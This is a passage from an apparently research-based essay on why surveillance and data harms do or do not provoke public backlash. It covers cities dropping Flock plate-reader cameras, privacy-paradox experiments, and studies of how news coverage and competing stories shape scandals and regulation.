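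On 26 August 2026 Tempe, a Democratic-leaning city in Arizona, switched off its Flock cameras, although its monthly audits had found no misuse. Three hours later the Republican-leaning town of Cave Creek did the same, because it could not control what outside agencies did with its data. That day the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Flock, and Bernie Sanders, on the left, promised a bill against the company.

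Counts of the departures vary by source. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites a campaign group's figure of 214 cities and counties since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over the cameras, listed 284 cancelled contracts between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. Its list covers all suppliers and includes the city of Newburgh, New York, twice. The backlash is real, but even 284 is under 6 percent of the more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies with Flock contracts, so most of the company's customers have not joined it so far.

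The Institute for Justice gives a one-line reason for each cancellation. None of the 30 entries for October mentions immigration or federal agencies. Most refer to residents' privacy concerns or public trust, and a few officials said they had better uses for the money. The summaries are too short to rule out unstated motives, but they suggest that sharing data with ICE helped start the backlash and that objections to the cameras themselves then kept it going. In a commercial poll by CivicScience, which fits this explanation, 41 percent of people with an opinion wanted to block federal access and 43 percent wanted to cancel the contracts altogether.

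Police officers misused Flock's license plate readers, but Flock took much of the blame. The police chief of Menasha, Wisconsin, told the council that the company's conduct elsewhere had greatly reduced his trust in it, and a commissioner in Frankfort, Kentucky, objected to relying on another company's rules. With Horizon, the blame fell mainly on the customer, the Post Office. The Post Office was a single national institution, whereas the plate readers are used by thousands of separate police departments, many of them popular locally, with only the Flock name in common.

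Flock's competitors did not clearly benefit. Tempe said it would not look for another supplier. Englewood, Colorado, cancelled its Flock contract and turned down cameras from Axon, and Albany, California, voted against Motorola's three days before its Flock contract ran out. Gioino (2026) reports in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* that Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, also cut its ties with Flock after criticism of a Super Bowl advertisement that Flock said it had nothing to do with.

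As concessions, the company cut its standard data retention period from 30 days to seven and began to require a case code for searches. The National Policing Institute's *The public has an opinion on ALPR cameras* gives some reason to expect such rules to help. It found that 54 percent of 1,435 adults opposed police use of plate readers in their community, but nearly 60 percent favoured keeping existing programmes, and many said that more safeguards would raise their support (Police1's *Survey* (2026)). As with the phone records in 2013, people were more lenient towards a programme already in place. Dozens of places still cancelled in September and October, after the company introduced the new rules. Council members hear from the residents who come to meetings, and such rules are unlikely to satisfy those residents.

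Party loyalty had less effect than it did in 2013. President Trump said he liked the cameras (TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*), but his most committed supporters backed them by only 46 percent to 40 in the Navigator poll. Republican politicians were among Flock's main critics. The company's customers were local governments of both parties, so attacking it did not mean attacking either side's president.

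### Whether the type of actor matters in itself

The vignette results suggest that the actor matters mostly as a clue to purpose. Participants still rated the FBI slightly more favorably than a commercial service once they knew what was being inferred, so the actor may also have some effect of its own. They rated data brokers as poorly as the commercial service throughout, perhaps because people object to brokers as such or because no stated inference was worse than what they already assumed.

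People seem to give more benefit of the doubt to actors they trust, and that trust depends more on the particular agency or government than on whether the actor is a public body or a business. The Republican figures for 2006 and 2013 are hard to explain otherwise. People can also lose this trust quickly. The police chief of Martinsville, Virginia, let his department's contract with Flock lapse because "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system".

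The evidence on whether the chance to leave matters is weaker, because none of these experiments varied it. Liu and Lee found that people who felt more control over their personal information accepted more surveillance. This feeling of control predicted acceptance better than concern about privacy did. But the feeling of control may be a result of accepting surveillance rather than a cause of it.

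The Flock case suggests that the option to leave a service matters most when someone can use it on other people's behalf. A driver cannot opt out of a camera at a junction, but a town council can cancel the contract, and Tempe's was worth only $80,000. No council could have cancelled the National Security Agency's collection of phone records, however many residents objected. Each town that leaves Flock also makes the network less useful to those that remain. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, gave this as a reason for not renewing.

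## Why people who say they value privacy rarely act on it

A town council can cancel a camera contract on behalf of everyone who drives past, but most people face data collection alone, as customers, and few of them stop using a service because of it. They tell pollsters that they care about privacy, then hand over their names, movements and shopping habits for a small discount. Researchers call this gap between stated concern and behavior the **privacy paradox**.

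Two works made the phrase "privacy paradox" common. *A Privacy Paradox* (Barnes, 2006) mostly contrasted two generations of Americans, adults who worried about intrusions on privacy and teenagers who freely posted personal information on social networks, often without realizing how public it was. *The Privacy Paradox* (Norberg, Horne and Horne, 2007) found a gap between what the same people said and did. Participants said which personal details they would be willing to give a company, and when a market researcher requested those details weeks later, they disclosed significantly more than they had said they would.

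Some economists infer from people's failure to protect their privacy that they do not value it much. If so, a company that misuses data has little to fear from its customers beyond complaints.

### A pizza and a gift card

In 2014 a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered every undergraduate $100 in bitcoin. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, built an experiment into the sign-up. They asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered a randomly chosen half of the students a pizza to share with those friends. Students could protect their friends by entering addresses that did not work, but a much smaller share did so when offered the pizza.

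The students also had to choose a digital wallet to hold the money, and the wallets differed in how much they revealed to companies, the government and the public. The website listed the wallets in random order, and that order affected which one students picked, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information made them less careful. Telling them more about the privacy trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences.

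The pizza result is weaker evidence than it looks because the students were giving away other people's data, a fellow student's email address is not very private, and the friends could get some of the pizza. The wallet result is harder to dismiss because the students' own financial records were at stake, and changing the order of the options on a screen was enough to change their choice.

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested whether people have a stable price for privacy. Research assistants at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh gave women a gift card for filling in a short survey. The card was either a $10 card, whose purchases the researchers would not link to the shopper's name, or a $12 card, whose purchases they would. Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other, while the rest chose between the two.

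| How the researchers offered the cards | Share who ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Started with the anonymous $10 card | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described second | 26.7% |
| Started with the identified $12 card | 9.7% |

Shoppers who value anonymity at more than $2 should end up with the anonymous $10 card rather than the $12 card, whichever of the four groups they are in, so the share who do should be about the same in each group. Instead, shoppers who started with the anonymous card were five times as likely to end up with it as those who would have had to give up $2 for it. Carelessness does not explain this, since 96 percent of a further group chose the anonymous card when it was also worth more.

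People tend to overvalue what they already have, but the effect seems unusually strong for privacy. *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans, none of whom had to pay the prices they named. The median respondent said they would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 a month to give it up. That is a ratio of 16, while a ratio of two is common for other goods.

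Most online services resemble the $12 card in that they collect data from the start, and the customer has to give something up to stop it. Few people do, though the same people might have refused to sell their data if the service had started out private. Acquisti and colleagues also suspect a vicious circle, in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less and so give more of it away.

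### How closely concern and behaviour are related

The experiments show people acting against their stated concern, while surveys can show whether people who worry more are also more careful. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcılar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries. People who were more concerned about privacy used social networks just as much as others, but shared somewhat less information and took more measures to protect it.

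The average correlation between privacy concern and sharing was −0.13, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 46 percent of the more concerned half of the population share more than the typical person, compared with 54 percent of the less concerned half.

A later analysis by Yu and colleagues (2020) put the correlation at −0.063 and concluded that the paradox exists. Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, reran the analysis, found errors in the statistics behind that conclusion, and noted that even −0.063 is distinguishable from zero. Dienlin has mostly published evidence against the paradox, as the article acknowledges. The question remains unsettled. Luu and Harrison (2026), in *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, drew on 305 papers because studies still gave conflicting results about what privacy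 concern leads to.

Some of the disagreement between studies arises because they ask about a worry that doesn't match the behavior. A general worry about "online privacy" poorly predicts whether someone posts holiday photographs. Peng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, reviewed 119 studies and sorted them by whether the worry was of the same kind as the information people disclosed. The two did not match in 66 percent of the studies that found no significant relationship between them, compared with 32 percent of those that found one.

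The relationship between concern and behavior is stronger when surveys ask about the same threat in both cases. *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026) surveyed 1,398 American social media users in 2023. Concern about companies and governments correlated at 0.25 with precautions against them, and the equivalent correlation for other users was 0.21. These correlations are modest, and they may be inflated if people who like to think of themselves as private exaggerate both their concern and their precautions.

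Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no paradox, but a correlation compares people with each other, and the paradox is also about how much everyone gives away. If worried users reveal a great deal and relaxed users slightly more, the correlation can be strong while nearly everyone shares far more than they would like.

### Trade, ignorance, temptation and lack of choice

Economists long assumed that people weigh the benefits of a service against the risk to their privacy and disclose information only when the exchange is worth it. This theory, the **privacy calculus**, explains why someone shares their location with a taxi app. It is harder to reconcile with polls such as a 2019 Pew survey, cited in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026), in which 81 percent of Americans thought that the risks of data collection outweighed the benefits.

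A second explanation is that people do not know what they are agreeing to. In 2023, 67 percent of American adults told Pew that they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data. People cannot judge how much harm sharing their data could do without knowing who will buy it or whether someone will steal it.

Other researchers blame a bias towards the present, in which people give in to the temptation of a discount today because any harm would come years later. To tell temptation from ignorance, Cofone offered 357 Americans a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they did not. They could choose at once or wait a week for an email describing the website, and all the vouchers arrived on the same date. People who fear temptation should be willing to pay to lock in the private option early, while people who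 lack information should be willing to pay to wait, so Cofone charged one group $1 for waiting and another $1 for deciding at once.

| Group | Private voucher at once | Public voucher at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding at once cost $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone interprets the jump from 22 to 61 percent as a preference for keeping options open, and concludes that uncertainty drives most privacy choices. But those who waited in the last group also earned an extra dollar for answering one more email, so they may have waited only for the money. The choices of people who gave up money are better evidence. Seventeen paid to wait and 12 paid to lock in privacy, a difference that chance could easily produce, so the experiment does little to settle which explanation is right.

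The MIT study is also evidence that ignorance is not the full explanation, since telling students more did not change their choices. Information can help when it is prominent and a close substitute is available. Acquisti and colleagues cite an experiment by Tsai and others in which shoppers paid somewhat more to buy from online stores with better privacy protection, but only when the researchers made the difference conspicuous.

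People often have no close substitute for a service that collects their data. A parent whose child's school posts its notices on Facebook cannot get them from a more private competitor. Where people do have a choice, privacy is usually bundled with something else. A pharmacy's loyalty card, for example, offers a discount but records the customer's medicines, and the customer must take both or neither. Some legal scholars add that companies design their websites to steer people towards disclosure. On this account, people's behaviour reflects the options companies give them and is weak evidence of what they want.

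### Digital resignation

In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation*, Nora Draper and Joseph Turow (2019) describe people who dislike data collection but do nothing because resistance seems futile. They call this **digital resignation** and argue that companies encourage it, for example by filling privacy policies with jargon and giving tracking harmless-sounding names. Resigned people and satisfied customers both click "agree", so researchers have to ask them how they feel to tell them apart.

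Turow, Hennessy and Draper did so in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a survey of 1,506 American adults. They asked whether three exchanges of data for benefits were acceptable:

- 91 percent rejected the idea that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information about people without their knowledge.
- 71 percent rejected the idea that free wifi in a store makes it fair for the store to monitor what they do online there.
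- 55 percent rejected the idea that a store may use what it knows about them to build a picture of them that improves its service.

Only about 4 percent accepted all three exchanges. The wording matters, because "without their knowledge" would make almost any deal sound unfair, and the third exchange, the mildest, divided people fairly evenly. Still, if the privacy calculus described most people, far more than 4 percent should have accepted all three.

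The survey also classed 58 percent of the sample as resigned, because they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. People who knew more about how marketers use personal information were more likely to accept a supermarket discount in exchange for their data, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance were the explanation. This makes sense if they believe that marketers already have their data and that they may as well take the discount.

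The survey cannot show that a sense of futility stops people from acting, because people who have never bothered to change a setting may find it comfortable to say that changing it would be pointless. Later tests also conflict. Van Ooijen and colleagues (2024) found that people who felt vulnerable took more precautions unless they were cynical about privacy, in which case they took fewer. Wang and colleagues expected a similar result but found that concern led cynical people to take slightly more precautions. However, their questions asked whether people were motivated to protect their privacy, and those who scored as cynical were also a little less concerned. Resigned people in Draper and Turow's sense are concerned, so this finding is weak evidence about them.

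Resignation best explains why people stay with large services they cannot easily replace. Small temptations and inconveniences better explain why the students gave up their friends' email addresses for pizza. Resignation does not explain that choice, because the students could have protected their friends by mistyping a few addresses.

### Solove's argument that there is no paradox

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2021) argues that the puzzle comes from confusing two things. In these studies, people decide about a particular risk in a particular setting, while in surveys they express an attitude to privacy in general. Someone who gives a shop an address so that it can deliver a sofa has judged that this shop is unlikely to misuse it, which doesn't mean they consider the address worthless. A low price in one exchange therefore cannot show how much a person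 values privacy, let alone how much the law should protect it.

This is a good reply to anyone who judges privacy law by how people respond to a $2 discount, but it doesn't explain all the evidence. Norberg, Horne and Horne asked people whether they would disclose specific details and then requested those same details, so the gap they found was not just between a general attitude and a specific choice. The gift-card shoppers had the same options in the same setting, yet their choices differed depending on which card they held first.

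Solove's argument explains why people's concern about privacy may not show in their shopping, but it leaves open why so few vote on it. A voter can support a privacy law without giving up any service, yet few choose a candidate on that basis. For most voters, privacy is a minor issue next to prices, crime and health.

### Why users may tolerate a product and still want it regulated

If resignation or a lack of alternatives keeps people on a service, their continued use does not show that they accept its harms. In the same 2023 Pew survey, *How Americans View Data Privacy*, 61 percent doubted that anything they did to manage their privacy would make much difference, while 72 percent wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data and only 7 percent wanted less. These views are consistent, because leaving a service is hard for one person and barely affects the company, whereas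 a law binds every company without requiring users to do anything. A failed boycott is therefore poor evidence that a law would be unpopular.

In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue that large platforms have an unusual kind of political power because consumers depend on them. Politicians hesitate to regulate a service that millions of voters use every day, and those voters may resist rules that threaten it. Culpepper and Thelen think this protection weakens when people start to see themselves as citizens and not only as customers, as can happen after a scandal.

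Uber's dispute with New York City in 2015 fits this argument. Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed to limit the growth of ride-hailing fleets, and Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits they could expect under the plan. Customers complained to the city, which shelved the limit. But in 2018, after several drivers had killed themselves and the streets had grown more crowded, the city council passed a cap.

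Users' support for a product does not always stop legislators from restricting it. In March 2024 the video app TikTok urged its American users to call Congress to oppose a bill that would ban it unless its Chinese owner sold it. Congressional offices received a huge number of calls, but six days later the House of Representatives passed the bill by 352 votes to 65. The bill's supporters presented it as a national security measure, which gave members a reason to disregard the callers.

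Whether users defend a company seems to depend largely on what a rule would take from them and who bears the harm. Uber's passengers stood to lose cheap, quick rides, while traffic and falling incomes hurt mostly other people. Instacart's customers lost nothing when the company stopped testing different prices on them, since they could still order groceries. Drivers had even less reason to defend Flock, because its cameras gave them no service they would miss. A company is therefore most exposed to backlash when its own users bear the harm and a remedy would let them keep the product.

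Many people who use AI disapprove of how it is run. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66 percent used AI regularly, 46 percent were willing to trust it, and 70 percent thought it needed regulation. These figures imply that at least 20 percent of respondents used AI regularly without being willing to trust it, and at least 36 percent used it regularly and thought it needed regulation.

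Respondents give up nothing by giving these answers, just as people give up nothing by saying they value privacy. Users may react differently to a rule that removes a product they like. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, and so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. A regulator who ordered the same withdrawal would probably have faced similar protests. Rules about testing, or about what a developer may do with people's conversations, would give these users much less reason to object.

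## How a harm wins or loses news coverage

Even voters who would support a rule on data collection or AI testing need a reason to think about the subject, and most get that reason from the news. Editors leave out most of what they could report, so two similar harms can get very different amounts of coverage.

### Whether the news decides what people worry about

**Agenda-setting** is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named it after studying the 1968 presidential election in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They asked 100 undecided voters what the government should concentrate on, and measured how prominently nine newspapers, magazines and television networks covered each issue over the same weeks. They grouped the main issues into five categories, including foreign policy, law and order, and civil rights. The correlation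 between how much the news emphasized these issues and how much voters did was almost perfect, at 0.967.

Even a match that close cannot show whether the coverage or the voters' concerns came first. Voters may have taken their priorities from the news, or editors may have picked stories that already worried their readers. Editors and voters may also both have been reacting to the Vietnam War and the riots of that year. Researchers later tracked coverage and opinion over many years and found that the two rose and fell together, but a war can increase news coverage and also worry people who never read newspapers.

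In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) tested whether news coverage makes people consider a problem more important. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch a recording of the previous evening's news on several days, without telling them that the recordings had been edited. In the first experiment, some participants saw four added stories, 18 minutes in all, about weaknesses in American defences, and others saw none. Those who saw the stories ranked defence sixth among eight national problems beforehand and second a day after the last broadcast. The other group's ranking of defence stayed the same. In the second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second among people who had watched stories about it. Stories about inflation had no effect, probably because participants had already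 rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20.

Each group had only 13 to 15 people, and the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions at random, which makes the effective sample even smaller. They also measured opinion only a day after the last broadcast, so the change may not have lasted. But the experiments show that coverage can cause concern as well as follow it. Viewers also gave a problem more weight in judging the president if it had been in the news, which Iyengar and colleagues called "priming". News coverage of a harm can therefore affect how people judge those in power.

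### Why attention moves on

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described the **issue-attention cycle**. At first, experts and campaigners know about a problem but the public does not. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that the country can solve it. They gradually learn what a solution would require, including sacrifices of their own, and many become discouraged or bored. Another problem then replaces it in the headlines. The old problem still usually gets more attention than it did at first, because the agencies and laws created while enthusiasm was high tend to survive.

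Downs thought a problem was most likely to gain public attention quickly and then lose it if it hurt a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited many other people, and was not exciting enough to hold an audience. Much of the harm from data collection fits this description.

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that problems compete for space in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures, courts and campaign groups. They objected to models in which each problem passes through a fixed sequence of stages, because these treat problems in isolation. Newspapers have limited space, committees can hold a limited number of hearings, and readers have limited sympathy. They also argued that problems do better if they are dramatic, fresh or suited to powerful interests. A problem that succeeds in one arena tends to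 succeed in others, because journalists, politicians and campaigners watch each other.

If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, a problem can lose news coverage because a stronger competing problem displaces it, even if no one has solved it or tired of it. The same harm should therefore get less coverage in a busy news week than in a quiet one.

### Disasters that struck during the Olympics

**News congestion** is how much other big stories compete for coverage at a given time. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg used it in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007) to study the U.S. response to about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002.

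"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" uses the Olympic Games as a natural experiment, in which circumstances sort cases almost as randomly as a coin toss. The Games compete with disasters for news coverage, but they don't affect when earthquakes strike or how much help the victims need. American television covered fewer disasters during the Olympics and at other times when big stories filled the bulletins, and the government was less likely to send relief. A disaster during the Games had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving American aid.

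During the Olympics, the loss of coverage is a better explanation than officials being distracted by the big story, because the Games give aid officials very little extra work. Distraction is a plausible explanation during a war, which keeps diplomats busy.

Eisensee and Strömberg also found that for every person killed by a volcano, 38,920 people had to die in a food shortage to have the same chance of television coverage. The multiple is so large because coverage rose slowly with the number of deaths, so it took an enormous death toll to make up for a moderate disadvantage. A factor of 38,920 is about 4.6 tenfold increases, so if each one added, say, 8 percentage points to the chance of coverage, a famine would start only about 37 points behind an eruption that killed as many people. The exact multiple is therefore not very reliable, but the direction is easy to believe. An eruption happens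 on a particular day in front of cameras, while a famine is a slow harm, like the ones that incident databases miss.

### When presidents suffer scandals

In *Scandal Potential*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan asked why presidents suffer scandals at some times and not at others. In his theory, the press and the opposition party produce a scandal together. The opposition wants to damage the president and needs news coverage to do it. Reporters want a big story and can quote opposition politicians to avoid looking biased. Either side can start an allegation, but it seldom grows into a scandal without the other's help. Nyhan cites Entman's view that potential scandals over the Bush administration's links to the energy company Enron faded because the opposition did not keep campaigning on them.

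Nyhan counted a controversy about the president or the executive branch as a "scandal" once a reporter used that word for it in a front-page *Washington Post* story. He found 28 in the 1,670 weeks from 1977 to 2008. The *Post* used the word sparingly, and ran almost 200 reports on Whitewater, a dispute over a property investment by Bill and Hillary Clinton, before calling it a scandal. The measure reflects what reporters and politicians thought, though, and many of these affairs interested the public very little.

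Scandals were more likely when the president was unpopular with supporters of the other party. Nyhan illustrates this with the 2003 leak of CIA officer Valerie Plame's identity, when only 16 percent of Democrats approved of President George W. Bush. If 80 percent had approved, as they did after the September 11 attacks, the estimated chance of a scandal that week would have fallen from 52 percent to 11 percent. Neither number should be taken literally, since a new scandal began in fewer than 2 percent of all weeks and the calculation had to assume a baseline for Bush, but the size of the drop is more informative. It also fits with how little blame Bush got for September 11.

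The effect of other news is harder to measure because a scandal itself takes up news coverage, and a president in trouble may create events to distract reporters, as Clinton's critics suspected he did when he ordered military strikes during the Monica Lewinsky affair. In a simple comparison, weeks with more competing news had slightly *more* new scandals.

Nyhan solved this with an **instrumental variable**, something that changes the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. The instrument was whether a week contained one of the most severe American hurricanes, earthquakes, plane crashes, mass shootings, mass suicides or celebrity deaths. Nyhan measured congestion by the length of the first three stories on the evening television news. The method estimates how much a disaster lengthens those stories and how much rarer scandals are in disaster weeks, then divides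 the second number by the first. For example, if disasters added two minutes and cut the weekly chance of a new scandal by 1.6 percentage points, each minute would account for 0.8 points.

Nyhan's per-minute estimate is large relative to the average weekly chance of a new scandal, which was only 1.7 percent. In a quiet week in March 1992, the *Post* first described the government's handling of loans to Iraq through an Italian bank's Atlanta branch as a scandal. Nyhan estimates that a story as big as the death of Princess Diana would have cut the chance of this from 10.5 percent to 3.6 percent. Competing news also reduced coverage of scandals already under way. At the height of the 2007 affair over the dismissal of federal prosecutors, a foreign war on the scale of the previous year's fighting between Israel and Lebanon would have cut the predicted number of front-page scandal stories that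 week from 0.67 to almost zero.

The estimate for new scandals is based on few scandals. None began in a disaster week, but scandals began only once every 60 weeks on average, so even 60 disaster weeks would contain none about a third of the time even if disasters had no effect. The evidence on the amount of coverage is stronger because it uses every front-page scandal story. Nyhan also got the same result for new scandals from a separate list based on the front page of *The New York Times*.

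The method fails if disasters affect scandals in ways other than by crowding the news. Politicians may hold back from attacking a president during national mourning, which would make the study overestimate the effect of congestion. Nyhan left out wars and terrorist attacks for this reason, but a mass shooting could have a similar, milder effect. A badly handled hurricane could also cause a scandal, which would bias the result the other way. Because the study does not follow individual allegations, it cannot show whether a disaster prevents a scandal or only postpones it.

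Nyhan, in *Media Scandals Are Political Events*, extended the work to state governors from 1977 to 2010. Governors with low approval ratings had more frequent and more intense scandals. To measure news congestion, Nyhan used natural disasters in neighbouring states that shared a television market. For example, many people in Idaho would have seen the eruption of Mount St. Helens in Washington on their local news. These disasters also reduced scandals. But scandals were no more common when the opposition controlled the legislature or the attorney general's office. This is surprising because both can investigate a governor, and it suggests that the opposition can promote a scandal with only a platform and a willing press.

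A lack of competing news may also have helped the Horizon affair get coverage. ITV began its drama about the affair on New Year's Day, when Parliament was not sitting and there was less political news. One case is not enough to tell whether the programme would have had less effect in a busier month.

### Which companies' data breaches become scandals

Most technology harms involve companies, and customers rarely hear about these harms from a political party. In *Now You See Me*, Han, Pollock and Graffin studied 224 data breaches that American public companies disclosed between 2015 and 2018. They took the breaches from a consumer group's database that draws on government records and other sources, so the list includes cases that no journalist covered. They counted the English-language articles about each breach in the two weeks after its disclosure.

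| Coverage in the first two weeks | Breaches |
|---|---|
| None | 140 |
| 1 to 39 articles | 71 |
| 40 articles or more ("scandalized") | 13 |

One breach accounted for 3,073 of the 6,814 articles, or 45 percent. The researchers counted 13 scandals because they drew the line at the top 5 percent of breaches. That cutoff doesn't affect the finding that nearly two-thirds of the breaches got no coverage, even though every company on the list was large enough to be publicly traded.

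Data breaches that exposed more accounts got more news coverage. Whether the stolen data included bank details or Social Security numbers made no detectable difference, although these can do far more damage than a list of email addresses. Breaches by hackers got much more coverage than those with other causes, such as lost equipment or careless staff, perhaps because a break-in makes a better story. Yet a company that loses data through its own carelessness is arguably more to blame.

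A company's status also affected whether a breach became a scandal. Han and colleagues measured status by the number of stock analysts who followed the company, giving more weight to analysts who covered more of its industry. Their estimates account for the company's size and its news coverage before the breach. A one-standard-deviation rise in status increased the chance of a scandal by 2.5 percentage points when few prominent companies in the same industry had recently had breaches, and by 6.9 points when many had. When many prominent companies in *other* industries had recently had breaches, status made almost no difference.

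Han and colleagues attribute this to how journalists work. A reporter who has written about breaches at Hilton and Hyatt can present one at Marriott as part of a pattern in the hotel business, but those stories don't help the reporter cover a breach at Walmart. The data fit this explanation, although the researchers did not ask journalists why they chose their stories.

Han, Pollock and Srikanth Paruchuri (2024) distinguish a company's reputation, which rests on the quality of its work, from its celebrity, which rests on public excitement about it. According to the Strategic Management Society, people tended to excuse a small breach at a company with a strong reputation, such as American Express, but a scandal became more likely as the breach got larger. Celebrity mattered less as the breach got larger, so a company that excites people can attract coverage even for a minor failure. Once coverage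 began to build on itself, celebrity mattered more and reputation less. This study uses the same 224 breaches as the first, so it does not independently confirm that study's findings.

Nyhan's theory applies only partly to companies, because they have no opposition party and so no equivalent of opposition voters' approval. Reporters still need protection against the charge that they are exaggerating a story's importance. Han and colleagues suggest that journalists feel safer with a story that others are also covering, and that earlier failures in the same industry assure them it is worth telling. Regulators, plaintiffs and campaign groups can also supply the quotable accusations that opposition politicians supply in Washington, as the postmasters did in their lawsuit.

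A crowded news agenda ought to affect coverage of companies as much as coverage of presidents, since both compete for the same pages. The data breach research does not settle whether it does. Han and colleagues found no sign that other breaches disclosed within a day of a given breach drew coverage away from it, but they did not measure how busy the rest of the news was.

### Muted coverage of AI

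The arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 looked like a good candidate for a moral panic, the sociologists' term for a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, looked for one in the Netherlands. They collected 2,056 articles that Dutch newspapers and news sites published between January and October 2023, and used software to rate how positive or negative each sentence about ChatGPT was. Over the same period they repeatedly surveyed a panel of Dutch adults, starting with more than 2,000 people and ending with 750 who had given usable answers throughout.

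News attention to ChatGPT rose at first and then declined. The tone of the articles did not become more negative, and the share of negative sentences fell. Over the year, people came to expect slightly less effect on society from ChatGPT, and their views of that effect became slightly more positive. By early February, 56 percent of the panel knew about ChatGPT, and the later surveys imply that close to 90 percent did by October.

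Among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, about 54 percent of those whose usual newspapers and sites covered it heavily had learned of it by the next survey, compared with about 45 percent of those whose outlets covered it less. The tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. This fits an old summary of agenda-setting, that the press has more influence over which topics people think about than over their opinions on them.

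The method may have missed some alarming coverage. The software rated only sentences that mentioned ChatGPT, so an article about AI and job losses could have counted as neutral. The researchers also used one early question about reading habits to estimate what each person had read, and such a rough measure makes small effects hard to find. The study ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it provides little evidence of how people react once a technology has a record of harm.

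In Canada, the complaint is that the press covered AI too calmly. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *Freezing out*, ask why established news organizations stress AI's economic promise and seldom convey the disputes about it among researchers and policymakers. They use "freezing out" for the processes that keep AI a "cold" controversy, a dispute among specialists that never becomes heated in public. A longer French-language report, *Entraîner l'actualité* (Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues), follows Canadian coverage of the excitement over AI from 2012 to 2021.

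*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, found that nearly 60 percent of British news articles about AI were tied to industry products, announcements or initiatives. A reporter who hears about a technology mainly from the companies that sell it will have little criticism to report.

Dandurand and colleagues' argument depends on how much controversy they think there should have been. During most of the years they studied, few Canadians could point to anyone whom AI had harmed, so editors may reasonably have seen nothing urgent. Nyhan's theory offers another explanation. The federal government began funding a national AI strategy in 2017, and reporters who rely on conflict between parties had little to write about unless the opposition attacked it. Either could explain the lack of controversy in the coverage, even if nobody intended to protect the industry. Both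 also imply that coverage could quickly become more contentious once AI had identifiable victims or politicians began to disagree about it.

### What social media change

Nyhan's presidential data stop in 2008, when a few newspapers and television networks still decided what most Americans heard about. By 2025, 54 percent of Americans got news from social media and video sites, more than from television (50 percent) or news websites and apps (48 percent), according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*. Someone harmed by a company can now reach millions with a video without persuading an editor.

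Established outlets still influence what people discuss online. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American news organizations to publish stories on an agreed topic in a randomly chosen week. Twitter users posted more about the topic that week, with the total increase equal to about 63 percent of a normal day's volume. Because the week was random, the increase can be attributed to the coverage. The Chapel Hill study could not establish cause in this way, although it found a correlation of 0.967 between news coverage and voters' priorities.

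The software that ranks social media posts also favours some harms over others. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's algorithm showed people more posts expressing anger and hostility towards political opponents than they would have seen in a feed of the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. A harm with an obvious villain, such as a police officer stalking someone, should therefore spread further than a large harm without one, such as a badly calibrated credit model.

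Public attention also moves on more quickly than it used to. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019) found that a popular Twitter hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013, but only 11.9 hours in 2016. Social media remove the limit on how many stories anyone can publish, but people have no more time to read them, so stories still compete for attention, as Hilgartner and Bosk described. Because feeds are personalised, an outcry that dominates one person's feed may never appear in their neighbour's.

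## How a scandal turns into demands for regulation

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. School shootings in the United States also get politicians' attention but do not often change the law. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes both cases, which together show that even a lot of attention to a harm does not always lead to new laws.

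### Focusing events

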